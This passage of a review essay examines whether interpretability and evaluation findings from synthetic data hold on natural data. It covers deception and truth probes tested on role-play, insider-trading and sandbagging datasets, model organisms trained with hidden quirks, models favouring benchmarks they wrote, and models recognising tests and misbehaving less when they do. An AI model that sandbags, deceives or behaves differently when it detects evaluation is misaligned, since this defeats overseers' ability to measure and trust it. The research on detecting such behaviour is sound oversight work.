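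Low overlap between circuits can also be misleading. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that search methods can find circuits with different structures that carry out the same computation, and warns against treating any one of them as *the* circuit for a task. If this is right, the useful test is to run the old circuit on the new prompts, as the previous study did, rather than count shared connections. The same paper cites earlier work in which the indirect-object circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs, so a circuit's function doesn't always carry over either.

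#### From templates to other text

Some circuits still work when the data changes. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studied how a model makes a verb agree with its subject when a phrase comes between them, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". The circuit was 83% sufficient on the original template and between 81% and 88% on most of six altered versions. It also worked with held-out subjects or verbs. It failed when the researchers added an adverb just before the verb, which seems a small change to a human reader.

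That study also found that copying the circuit's activations from other templates into the simplest one still controlled which verb the model chose, but copying in the opposite direction worked poorly. If the researchers had tested only one direction, they could have reported either success or failure, depending on which they chose.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested circuits on natural text. It used synthetic sequences to find induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. It then switched off four of these heads in one model, OLMoE, while the model processed web pages. Where a pattern was repeating, this affected the model's top choice 7.5 times as much as switching off random heads from the same layers. So the heads found on synthetic data did the same job on natural text. For more complicated tasks, including identifying indirect objects,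 the paper reports that different families of models rely on different patterns of attention, so a search designed for one family doesn't work on another.

The comparison data can matter as much as the examples of the behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) looks for components that respond more to one set of prompts than to a contrasting set. In an experiment on Google's Gemma 2, it kept the main prompts fixed and changed only the contrasting ones. For a task about toxic text, replacing the contrasting prompts with ordinary web text produced a circuit with almost entirely different connections (an overlap of 0.07), but steering with the new circuit had a similar effect. For sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, the same replacement made the method fail completely. The sycophancy prompts were multiple-choice questions and the web text wasn't, so the method couldn't separate sycophancy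 from the format.

These studies make it reasonable to expect that heads found on a template will still matter on similar prompts. There is much less reason to trust the exact connections, or a neat account of what they do, until someone has tested them on other sentences.

### Truth probes

Probes for truth have a longer history of failing to transfer to new data. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) found that such probes failed on negated statements.

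Negation is a useful test of whether a probe detects truth. "Cats are mammals" is true and "Cats are birds" is false, but "Cats are not mammals" is false and "Cats are not birds" is true. A probe that detects only whether "cats" and "mammals" belong together would get both plain statements right and both negated ones wrong. In the formula above, *p* goes from 1 to 0 and *q* from 0 to 1. A probe for truth would get all four right. The facts are the same in both sets, so missing knowledge can't explain the failure.

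*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion, suggesting that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. The researchers trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topics, using Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. If the paper is right, a failure on an older or weaker model needn't apply to a stronger one. However, the researchers counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe with an AUC of 0.55 would pass despite being nearly useless for deciding which statements to believe.

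Marks and Tegmark (2023) proposed a simpler probe, based on the difference between a model's average activations on true and false statements. Another limit of this line of work is that its training data consisted of bare factual statements, while people mostly use language models in conversations. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that a probe of this type can perform poorly in chats, and therefore trained a second version on statements in a chat format.

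One study compared eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies or deception on role-play data. The probes differed mainly in their training data. Some were called "deception probes" although their training examples taught them to detect lies. A person can deceive someone with a true statement, or say something false without deceiving anyone, as when playing a part that everyone understands. A probe can't learn this distinction from data in which every deceptive reply is also false.

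Collecting different data seems to help more than collecting more of the same data. Checkervarty cites a 2024 study by Liu, Chen and colleagues, who found that truthfulness probes trained on 10 examples per dataset were as accurate as those trained on 800, but that adding more datasets kept improving the probes. This may be because each dataset has its own surface cue. A probe that relies on one dataset's cue will do badly on the rest of its training data, so training will favour whatever the datasets have in common.

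### Deception probes on one another's data

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for probes that separated honest from deceptive responses by Llama 3.3 70B. In 2026, an independent researcher recalculated the AUCs from Apollo's released scores and got exactly the same values, then tried a similar method on five smaller models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

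The new test used three of Apollo's datasets. In one, the model plays a character (84 honest dialogues and 203 deceptive ones). Another involves insider trading (80 and 91), and the third contains examples of sandbagging (512 and 420). For each small model, the researcher trained one probe on each dataset and tested it on the other two, for a total of 30 tests across all the models.

On new examples from their own dataset, the probes had average AUCs between 0.88 and 0.91. On other datasets, their average AUC was 0.468, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The five lowest scores, from 0.157 to 0.273, came from probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging. These probes usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Without those five scores, the average was about 0.52.

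Inverting the scores of a consistently reversed probe would give AUCs between about 0.73 and 0.84, but a developer would need labelled examples from the new setting to know that the scores were reversed. She could use those examples to train a better probe.

The researcher warns that these results don't show that Apollo's were wrong or that all deception probes fail. The test didn't include the 70B model. The data were also off-policy, because the small models read the large model's responses instead of writing their own, and a model may not represent another model's deception as it would its own. The formats differed too, with free-form dialogues in the role-play data and multiple-choice answers in the sandbagging data. Even in the 1B model, the sandbagging probes had AUCs of 0.99 or more on their own dataset, which suggests that the dataset has an easy shortcut. A surface cue that went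 with deception in one dataset and honesty in the other could reverse the scores, but the experiment can't show whether this happened.

The source of the responses is worth testing separately, since developers often have no on-policy examples of the behaviour they want to detect. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch, Dower and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of generating training responses for probes of eight behaviours. According to Checkervarty's summary, the effect of the generation method varied greatly between behaviours and was largest for those defined by the intent behind a response rather than its wording. Kirch and colleagues also changed the domain of the data, and the performance of deception probes fell most.

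A refusal is visible in the text whoever wrote it, so a refusal from another chatbot is a reasonable training example. But the same false answer can come from a mistake, role-play or an attempt to deceive. If the model under study only reads such an answer, its activations may not contain the intent that the label describes. Good results with synthetic data on politeness or refusal are therefore weak evidence that the same approach will work for deception.

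### How far synthetic training data carries

For some concepts, findings hold on data very different from the data that produced them. McKenzie and colleagues trained high-stakes probes on conversations written by GPT-4o, and the probes had an average AUC above 0.91 on six outside datasets. The researchers had set aside no development examples from two of those datasets, so they couldn't have adjusted the probes to suit those two.

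The probes still responded to surface cues, even though the training texts had been filtered for telltale words. In handwritten tests, a probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also misclassify requests for advice on "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes. A probe can therefore have a high average score across several datasets and still make predictable mistakes on certain wordings, which matters if people can choose their words to avoid detection.

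Checkervarty asked how many synthetic conversations a probe needs, and why the number differs between concepts. He trained probes for three concepts:

- *high-stakes*, whether a situation could lead to serious harm;
- *harmful*, whether following the assistant's reply could hurt someone;
- *instruction*, whether the reply does what the user asked.

He tested each concept on several kinds of conversation, with one dataset for each kind. In most of the *harmful* datasets and all of the *instruction* ones, the positive and negative examples share the same user message and differ only in the reply. A probe that detects only the topic therefore scores no better than guessing on these datasets.

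For each concept, he trained probes on between 10 and 590 synthetic conversations and fitted a curve to the results:

*A*(*n*) = *L* + (*U* − *L*) / (1 + (*n*/*m*)⁻ᵏ)

Here *A*(*n*) is the AUC after *n* training examples, *L* is the starting level, *U* is the level the curve approaches, and *k* controls how steep the curve is. The "half-gain size" *m* is the number of examples that gives half the total improvement. He also trained probes on one kind of conversation at a time and tested them on the others.

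| Concept | Kinds of conversation | Half-gain size, typical curve | Half-gain size, training and testing on one kind | AUC on other kinds, synthetic data | AUC on other kinds, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 4 | 22 | 7 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful | 4 | 22 | 7 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Instruction | 6 | 164 | 11 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

For a single kind of conversation, probes for all three concepts need about the same small amount of data. The difference comes from how well a probe trained on one kind works on another. A medical emergency and a dangerous computer command are both high-stakes, and training on examples of one seems to help with the other. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing for no reason, contradicting a document the user supplied, or sticking to an earlier answer after the user provides new information. Training a probe on one of these failures helps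 little with the others.

Checkervarty offers a rule for estimating the extra data in advance. If a concept has *K* kinds and a probe trained on one kind has an average AUC of *T* on the rest, the mixed training set should be larger than the set for one kind by a factor of about

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

*R* is 1 when *T* = 1, because examples of any kind work equally well, and equals *K* when *T* = 0.5, because examples of one kind don't help with another. For *instruction* on real data, the rule gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41, or about 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. The rule's estimate was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of 14 real datasets and 8 of 13 synthetic ones, so it's good enough for planning a budget but not much more.

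The last two columns of the table show that probes trained on real examples of one kind also did poorly on real examples of another, especially for *instruction*. They transferred less well than synthetic probes did to other synthetic data, perhaps because conversations from a single generator resemble one another more. Training on real conversations didn't make a probe generalize unless those conversations also covered the right situations.

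Real data did have a clear advantage when the training and test examples were of the same kind. Probes trained on real examples reached AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00, while those trained on synthetic examples levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Generating more examples of the same sort didn't close this gap. Basing the generator's prompts on samples of the real data helped much more, raising the level by as much as 0.23. The synthetic conversations apparently lacked something that the real ones had.

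This is probably the best direct comparison of real and synthetic training data for probes, but it covers only three concepts, and six of the fourteen datasets belong to one of them. Most of the experiments used one linear probe design on one model, though the order of the concepts held on three smaller models. It would be useful to know where deception falls in that order. The failures to transfer between role-play and sandbagging suggest that it is more like *instruction* than *high-stakes*, in which case a few hundred examples of one sort of deception wouldn't be enough.

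Researchers with very few real examples can also mix the two sources. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) found, in tests on spam and honesty, that adding positive examples written by a language model could help about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. This is probably because a thousand variations on five real examples still contain the quirks of those five, along with any quirks the generator adds. The paper also found that, with only one to ten real positives, keeping thousands of negative examples worked better on average than cutting them down to match.

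### When synthetic data trains the model itself

In the studies so far, researchers chose data to examine an existing model. The data used to train a model can also affect a finding. Researchers often test interpretability methods on a "model organism", a model they have trained to behave in an unusual way. Since they know the behaviour, they can check whether a method finds it.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 of these models from two small base models. Some stated false facts about baking cakes, some favoured Italian food, and others brought up submarines whenever the topic was military. The researchers used several training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often, because a stronger quirk would by itself make a model easier to interpret.

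For the submarine quirk, the researchers also compared models trained on examples from existing datasets with models trained on examples that a language model had generated. The table shows how often each model mentioned submarines in response to 435 military prompts. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and transcript training uses example conversations. "Mixed" means they added unrelated data.

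| Training method | Existing data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO as part of the model's original training | 80.5% | 73.6% |
| DPO afterwards, mixed | 77.5% | 80.5% |
| DPO afterwards, unmixed | 74.9% | 80.7% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 76.6% | 67.8% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 75.2% | 74.3% |

The five models trained on synthetic data were less interpretable. The logit lens, which converts activations into the words they make most likely, gave less weight to words related to submarines. The quirk was also harder to identify with steering. A weaker quirk can't be the whole explanation, because two of the five models mentioned submarines more often than their counterparts.

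This result would surprise anyone who expects synthetic data to make interpretability look too easy. Szablewski and colleagues suggest elsewhere in the paper that model organisms may be easy to interpret partly because their training text is unnatural in style. If generated text is the less natural of the two, that explanation predicts the opposite of their submarine result. They haven't identified which features of the data caused the difference.

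But the evidence is thin. It comes from five pairs of models that share one small base model, one quirk and the same two data sources, so they are closer to one comparison repeated five times than to five independent ones. The paper also isn't entirely consistent about the result. Its main text reports lower scores for every model and every method, while the caption to the relevant figure qualifies this with "generally" and mentions only the logit lens and steering, omitting the activation oracle, the other method in the figure.

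The study has better support for its wider finding that models with the same quirk, at about the same strength, differ greatly in how easily interpretability methods can identify it. The training method that made one quirk easiest to identify often didn't do so for another. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, though the researchers checked this only for the cake-baking models. When they trained new models on the outputs of the old ones, activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time, down from 41.1%. An interpretability method's success on one model organism therefore depends heavily on how that model was built.

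### What would settle the question

Most of these studies can't show whether existing or constructed data give more durable findings, because they change several things at once. A synthetic training set and a natural test set may differ in topic, format, length and the meaning of the labels, and any of these could explain why a probe does worse on the natural set. The usual comparison also doesn't measure how much worse a probe does when it moves from one natural dataset to another. For example, the politeness classifiers scored almost 11 points lower on Stack Exchange when they were trained on Wikipedia requests, although both sources are natural.

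A better experiment would start with one concept and one written definition of it. Several teams would each build a dataset for the concept without seeing the others' work, and several more datasets would come from existing text. The same people would label everything without knowing where each item came from. The researchers would then train a probe on each dataset, using equal numbers of examples, and test it on all the others. They would also split each dataset in half to measure how much results vary when the source stays the same.

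The important comparison would be how much performance probes lose on natural test data when they are trained on constructed data versus a different natural dataset. If the losses are similar, the origin of the data matters less than its variety, and researchers should spend their effort on covering more situations. If the probes trained on constructed data lose clearly more, that would support the rule of using existing data first. The experiment would need to cover different kinds of concepts, because the results for *high-stakes* and *instruction* differ so much. The collection of 113 datasets used to test sparse autoencoders shows that researchers can manage comparisons on this scale.

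For circuits, the equivalent would be to search for one circuit on templates and another on natural sentences that require the same computation, then run each circuit on the other's data. The natural sentences would be harder to find and align, but researchers could switch components off without matched pairs, as the induction-head study did.

Politeness would be a good concept to start with, since natural examples are plentiful and people can label them. Half of the experiment can't be run on deception yet, because researchers lack reliably labelled natural examples.

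## Do constructed tests measure the same thing as natural ones?

When people disagree about whether constructed tests measure "the same thing" as natural ones, they may mean the same ranking of models, the same difficulty or the same behaviour. The evidence is much better for ranking than for behaviour. Suppose the politeness researcher asks several chatbots to score the politeness of the Wikipedia requests, then of requests written by a language model. The two tests could rank the chatbots in the same order even if one is much easier, or they could be equally hard and produce different rankings. If she wants to know how a chatbot behaves, such as whether it stays polite to a rude user, good scores on both tests may not be enough, because the chatbot might still be curt with real users.

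### Ranking

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest agreement between constructed and natural tests. In its program, BenchMaker, a language model (GPT-4o mini by default) writes multiple-choice questions from a short description of the ability to be tested, checking its work at each step. The model then answers each question several times. If its most common answer differs from the recorded one, it compares the reasoning behind the two and picks one. BenchMaker treats a question as hard if the model's answers often disagree with the recorded one, and shows the model these questions when asking for harder ones.

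The researchers wrote 21 descriptions to match the subjects of three human-made benchmarks, and BenchMaker generated 500 questions for each. The researchers then tested twelve language models on both versions. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the models' scores on the two versions, which is 1 if the scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

| Human-made benchmark | What it tests | Questions from a simple prompt | Questions from BenchMaker |
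|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 0.687 | 0.935 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 0.850 | 0.967 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday situations | 0.821 | 0.958 |

BenchMaker's average is 0.953. The Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of the models, averages 0.966.

These figures depend heavily on which models took the tests. Ten of the twelve were small open models, some much weaker than others, and the other two were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus. A test can rank such a mixed group well and still be useless for comparing models of similar strength. For example, suppose six chatbots get these scores out of 100 on two politeness tests.

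| Chatbot | Wikipedia requests | Constructed requests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 25 |
| B | 35 | 38 |
| C | 50 | 55 |
| D | 78 | 84 |
| E | 80 | 81 |
| F | 82 | 79 |

The Pearson correlation across all six chatbots is 0.99. Across D, E and F alone it is −0.99, because the constructed test reverses their order. Nearly all of the agreement comes from the three weak chatbots, but anyone choosing a chatbot would choose among the other three. The Spearman correlation is lower, at 0.77, though the same reversal lowers it less as the number of models grows. With twelve models, a test that reversed the top three and kept the rest in order would have a Spearman correlation of 0.97, slightly above BenchMaker's average.

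In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) generated questions from documents. Their program splits a document into sections, has a language model list the topics in each, and asks for one difficult question per topic. They tried it on 100 passages from each of twelve datasets that already had questions written by people. The models under test had to answer without seeing the passages.

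Pooled questions from five generators had a Spearman correlation with the human questions of 0.91 for multiple choice but only 0.61 for open-ended questions. For individual generators, the Spearman correlation on multiple choice ranged from 0.25 for a small Llama model to 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%, and the Pearson correlation fell to 0.28. A researcher who picks one generator without checking it against human questions could get any of these results.

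Majurski and Matuszek also recreated six subjects of MMLU-Pro from free textbooks. Results on the recreated and original versions had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 and a Spearman correlation of 0.83. They don't yet consider the method suitable for the strongest models, which are often the ones people most want to compare.

Both studies compared constructed questions with adapted ones, which may have made the agreement look closer. Yuan and colleagues turned MATH into a multiple-choice test, using mistakes by language models as the wrong options. Majurski and Matuszek had a language model rewrite nearly all the human-written questions so that they made sense without the passage.

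### Difficulty

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested whether a language model could write questions as hard as those in two respected reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities in a passage. Both have contrast sets. In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly all of a man's possessions except a guitar and a car. In an edited version, the guitar is destroyed too, and the model has to say for each version whether he could still use the guitar.

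GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions and edits, and the researchers revised their prompts repeatedly until most of the results followed the original guidelines. Sixteen language-processing researchers and doctoral students then compared the generated items with human-written ones. They judged the generated items valid more often in four of six categories, including questions for both tests. But each category had only 31 or 32 items of each kind, and the largest difference in favour of the generated ones was four items. It is therefore safer to conclude that the generated items looked about as good as the human-written ones, not better.

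Most of the generated items were easier for language models, as the table shows. Each cell gives the score on human items first, then the score on generated ones.

| Model | CondaQA, single questions | CondaQA, all four versions right | DROP, single questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
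| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 |

The average gain on single questions was 21 points for DROP and 7 for CondaQA. On DROP, the five models kept the same order. On CondaQA, when a model had to get all four versions right, Llama ranked first on the human sets but last on the generated ones. The percentages are consistent with only 43 human sets and 44 generated ones, so Llama went from 22 correct sets to 16. That is weak evidence that the ranking changed, but these models are closer in strength than BenchMaker's twelve, and their order is clearly less secure.

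Human authorship may not explain the whole gap in difficulty. DROP accepted only questions that an older reading program couldn't answer, and Gill and colleagues didn't require this of the questions GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Gill and colleagues also kept a generated question only if at least two of three people gave the same answer, which would have removed some of the questions that models find hardest.

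Question length doesn't explain it either. Gill and colleagues found that the human CondaQA questions were longer than the generated ones. Majurski and Matuszek found the reverse in their data, where generators that wrote very long questions tended to produce easier tests. They suspect that the extra detail helps a model recall the answer.

Generators can also write hard questions when asked. In BenchMaker's tests, the models got 77% of the hardest fifth of the generated mathematics questions wrong, compared with 75% for MATH. For common sense, the figures were 71% and 57%. But models can also get a question wrong because it is faulty. When Yuan and colleagues added two checks for mistakes to an earlier version of BenchMaker, the error rate on the hardest mathematics questions fell from 63% to 52%, probably because wrong answer keys had made the models look worse. They checked 80 of the final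 questions by hand and found three with the wrong recorded answer and three with no right option. In one published example, Mark wins an award without thanking his sister Lily, and the model has to choose her reply. All four options congratulate him and complain that he overlooked her, so it's hard to see why only the third should be right.

This is less of a problem in programming, because a computer can check answers by running them. In *InfoSynth*, Garg, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write variations on existing Python problems, such as adding up a list that contains other lists. Their program ran each solution against its tests and sent the results back to GPT-4o so it could correct errors. The researchers checked 100 problems from each of six sets and found that 96% to 98% were correct. They also report that the problems were harder than those in earlier generated sets. However,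 the program drops any problem that GPT-4o can't solve, so this method can't show which problems are beyond GPT-4o's ability.

Using a stronger model to generate the tests may help, though the evidence is mixed. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that more capable models tended to write better and more complex tests for conversational agents. But replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o in BenchMaker raised the correlation with MATH only from 0.935 to 0.941.

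Constructed data can also make a test too easy when the task is to grade someone else's work. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared how well language models grade mathematical reasoning written by real students and by other models, and found that they grade the models' reasoning substantially better. It attributes this partly to language models being more familiar with the style and typical mistakes of machine-written answers.

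### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

If a language model writes a test and then takes it, its score may be too high. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, measured this for seven models. They divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, so that an easy test wouldn't look like favouritism. The self-bias is then

*B* = (relative score on the model's own test) − (relative score on a human-made test)

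A model that is exactly average on the human test has a relative score of 1. If its *B* is 0.10, it scores 10% above average on its own test. The seven models had an average *B* of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

The researchers then looked for the cause by changing one part of the test at a time. When a model only paraphrased human questions, its advantage was about 0.02 in mathematics, and it was similar when the model chose the topics. When the model only supplied the answers to human questions, its advantage was 0.092. So the main problem is that a model makes the same mistake when recording the answer and when taking the test, and its wrong answer is marked correct.

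This weakens an argument that faulty questions don't matter much for rankings. In the BenchMaker paper, Yuan and colleagues show that if two models are equally likely to match the recorded answer on a faulty question, the faults leave the direction of the difference between them unchanged. Suppose instead that models A and B have true accuracies *a* and *b*, a share *K* of the questions is faulty, and the models match the recorded answer on those questions with probabilities *p* and *q*. The difference between their measured scores is

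(1 − *K*)(*a* − *b*) + *K*(*p* − *q*)

If A wrote the test, *p* is probably larger than *q*. If 7.5% of the questions are faulty, *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, A gains three points, enough to change the order of two close competitors.

A model can rank higher on a test it wrote, and higher still when it also grades the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write passages to translate, mostly in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. When a separate program graded the translations, each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher, on average, on its own passages than on the other models' passages. When the model that wrote the passages also graded the translations, the advantage rose to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and each of the three ranked itself first.

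This was partly because the passages were repetitive in ways specific to each model. The researchers found ten or more repeated four-word sequences in 22% of Gemini's passages, and a model translated its own repetitive text better than other models did. They expect the effect to be small in widely used languages, where the models write more varied text, so the figures probably overstate the problem for an English test.

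Other researchers have found no overall advantage for models tested on questions or tasks from their own model family. *ProMQA* (2024) found no sign that models did better on their own questions about videos of people carrying out tasks, perhaps because the models wrote the questions from text alone. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that use software tools, compared each model's success on tasks from its own family with its success on the rest. The average difference was only 0.5 points, but individual models showed large differences in both directions. GLM-5.1 completed 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others, while MiniMax-M3 did 19 points worse on its own family's tasks than on the others.

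These differences may reflect task difficulty rather than favouritism. A family that writes easy tasks will seem to favour its own models, and one that writes hard tasks will seem to penalise them. To tell difficulty from favouritism, the researchers would need to compare GLM-5.1 with other models on the same tasks, as *Silencer* does. Whatever the cause, leaving out GLM-5.1's own-family tasks lowers its overall score from 50.3% to 46.4%, level with the model in third place, so both scores are worth reporting.

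Researchers can reduce the generator's advantage by giving it less to decide. In *SOMA* (2026), a test about people's movements in video, Gemini 2.5 Flash only fills in fixed question templates, and the right and wrong answers come from existing labels. Researchers can also combine several generators, as *Silencer* does. Its models paraphrase one another's questions and answer again after seeing the other models' answers. It then gives more weight to the tests that agree best with the combined result. This raised the average correlation with human-made benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. Because the method relies on agreement, it can't correct a mistake that all the generators share.

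### Behaviour in tests and in real use

A model may behave differently if it detects that it's being tested, so researchers testing behaviour need to know whether their data look like something from real use. A test of ability can still be useful even if the model detects that it's a test.

Needham and colleagues (2025) found that frontier models could distinguish evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts at well above chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes this result and the difficulty of measuring awareness in other ways. Many developers have a language model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 made such remarks in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. These figures alone would suggest that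 awareness had fallen, but when the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

Asking the model may prompt it to notice something it had missed while doing the task. Donnelly and colleagues also tried three kinds of method for detecting awareness from a model's activations, but none worked reliably.

The results for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B show which data the model recognized as a test. A language model searched Qwen's reasoning for two kinds of remark: that a prompt looked like a test question, and that somebody was evaluating Qwen.

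| Data | Remarks about a test question | Remarks about being evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 44.5% | 1.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.0% | 2.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.5% | 14.0% |
| SG-Bench (attempts to get round safety training) | 6.0% | 29.5% |
| AgentHarm (harmful tasks for AI agents) | 2.0% | 0.5% |
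| WildChat (real conversations) | 7.5% | 9.5% |

A researcher can't tell from an item's source whether the model thought it was being tested. People wrote TruthfulQA, yet the model often noticed that the questions belonged in a test, while it rarely made either kind of remark about the AgentHarm tasks. The model also made these remarks about some real conversations, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. Some of those apparent false alarms may be correct, since users test chatbots too.

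How much this matters depends on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite studies in which altering this awareness changed behaviour on safety tests, though the size and direction varied between models. They also cite one study of open models in which adding or removing remarks about testing had at most a small effect on the answers.

If the effect is large, it can make a new model look safer than the old one when nothing else has changed. Suppose that a model recognises a share *r* of the tests, misbehaves at a rate *t* when it recognises a test, and misbehaves at a rate *u* when it doesn't. The evaluator measures

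*rt* + (1 − *r*)*u*

If *t* is 5% and *u* is 20%, the measured rate is 18.1% for a model that recognises 12.5% of the tests and 13.2% for one that recognises 45.5%. Both would misbehave 20% of the time with real users, provided they don't mistake real use for a test.

One response is to build evaluations from real use, as OpenAI has done with production conversations, which are conversations users had with its models. The researchers cut off a conversation just before one of the chatbot's replies, have a new model write that reply, and grade it. They don't have to invent believable users, and the mix of topics matches what people bring to the product.

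Using real conversations has considerable drawbacks. Users may have told the chatbot about their health, their employer or their family, so the developer needs their permission and has to remove identifying details. Replacing every name with the same placeholder may make the conversation look artificial. Outside researchers usually can't see the data, so they can't check the labels or repeat the test on a rival's model. Most real requests have no recorded right answer, so a person or a language model has to judge the replies, and a language model may give higher ratings to replies in its own style.

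Real conversations also can't be continued very far with a new model, because the user's next message was a response to the old model's reply and may make no sense after the new one. The developer can have a language model play the user from that point, but the rest of the conversation is then synthetic. Production data can't replace constructed scenarios for testing deception and other behaviours that rarely appear in real conversations.

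Outsiders can use WildChat, a public dataset that Donnelly and colleagues describe as a loose but useful stand-in for deployment data. However, its users were anonymous, which may have attracted more toxic conversations. Many of its prompts also resemble tests because they are attempts to get round a chatbot's safety training.

### One behaviour, three sources of data

A better study would test the same models for one behaviour, using natural, adapted and constructed items. Staying polite to rude users would be a suitable behaviour, because it occurs often enough in real conversations and people can judge it.

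The natural items would be conversations, shared with permission, in which a user became rude. For the adapted items, a language model would reword the user's messages without changing what they ask for. For the constructed items, several language models would write rude users from a description. People would grade all the chatbots' replies without knowing the source of the items. If the chatbots behaved differently on the natural and adapted items, the wording would be the cause. If they behaved alike on those two but differently on the constructed items, the likely cause would be the situations the language models chose.

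The study should include several models that are close in strength. Distinguishing two models that succeed 80% and 82% of the time would take roughly 3,000 items from each source, or fewer if the models tend to fail on the same items. As in the experiment proposed for probes, the researchers should also compare results from two halves of the natural items. *BenchBench* (2026), a study of how well language models write benchmarks, recommends measuring validity, difficulty and the stability of rankings separately, because one overall score can hide a failure in any of them.

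Even this study would not show whether the models behave the same way after release. To find out, a developer could record each model's rate of rude replies in the three tests before release, then measure the rate in real conversations afterwards and see which test predicted it best. The developer could publish these four rates for each model without releasing anyone's conversations.

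## Can a public dataset be trusted after models have trained on it?

A public dataset can still be useful after models have trained on it, but a high score becomes harder to interpret. Contamination, where a model's training data included the test items, can inflate the score. So can gradual tuning to a test that many teams reuse. If a hundred teams each try ten politeness classifiers on the same requests and publish only their best, quirks of those requests will inflate some of the published scores, even if no classifier was trained on the requests.

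### Tuning to a shared test

Before language models, researchers worried mostly about tuning. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for it in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures on which researchers had competed for almost ten years. They built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected pictures from the photo site Flickr and asked at least ten crowd workers per picture whether it showed a given object. They then chose pictures that workers had accepted about as often as the old ones. This gave 10,000 new pictures for ImageNet, and a similar effort gave 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

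Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. To see what might explain this, let *A*(old) and *A*(new) be a model's accuracy on the two test sets, and let *D* and *D*′ be its accuracy on an unlimited supply of pictures of the old and new kinds. Then

*A*(old) − *A*(new) = [*A*(old) − *D*] + [*D* − *D*′] + [*D*′ − *A*(new)]

The first bracket is the effect of tuning, the second is any difference between the two kinds of picture, and the third is chance, which is at most about one point for 10,000 pictures.

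Recht and colleagues compared models from different years because a single model's results couldn't separate the effect of tuning from that of a difference in the pictures. Later models lost less accuracy on the new test than earlier ones, although they came after more rounds of tuning and should have lost more if tuning had caused the drop. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% on the old test to 95.5% on the new one, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of models barely changed. The researchers acknowledged that tuning might still have raised every model's score by the same amount.

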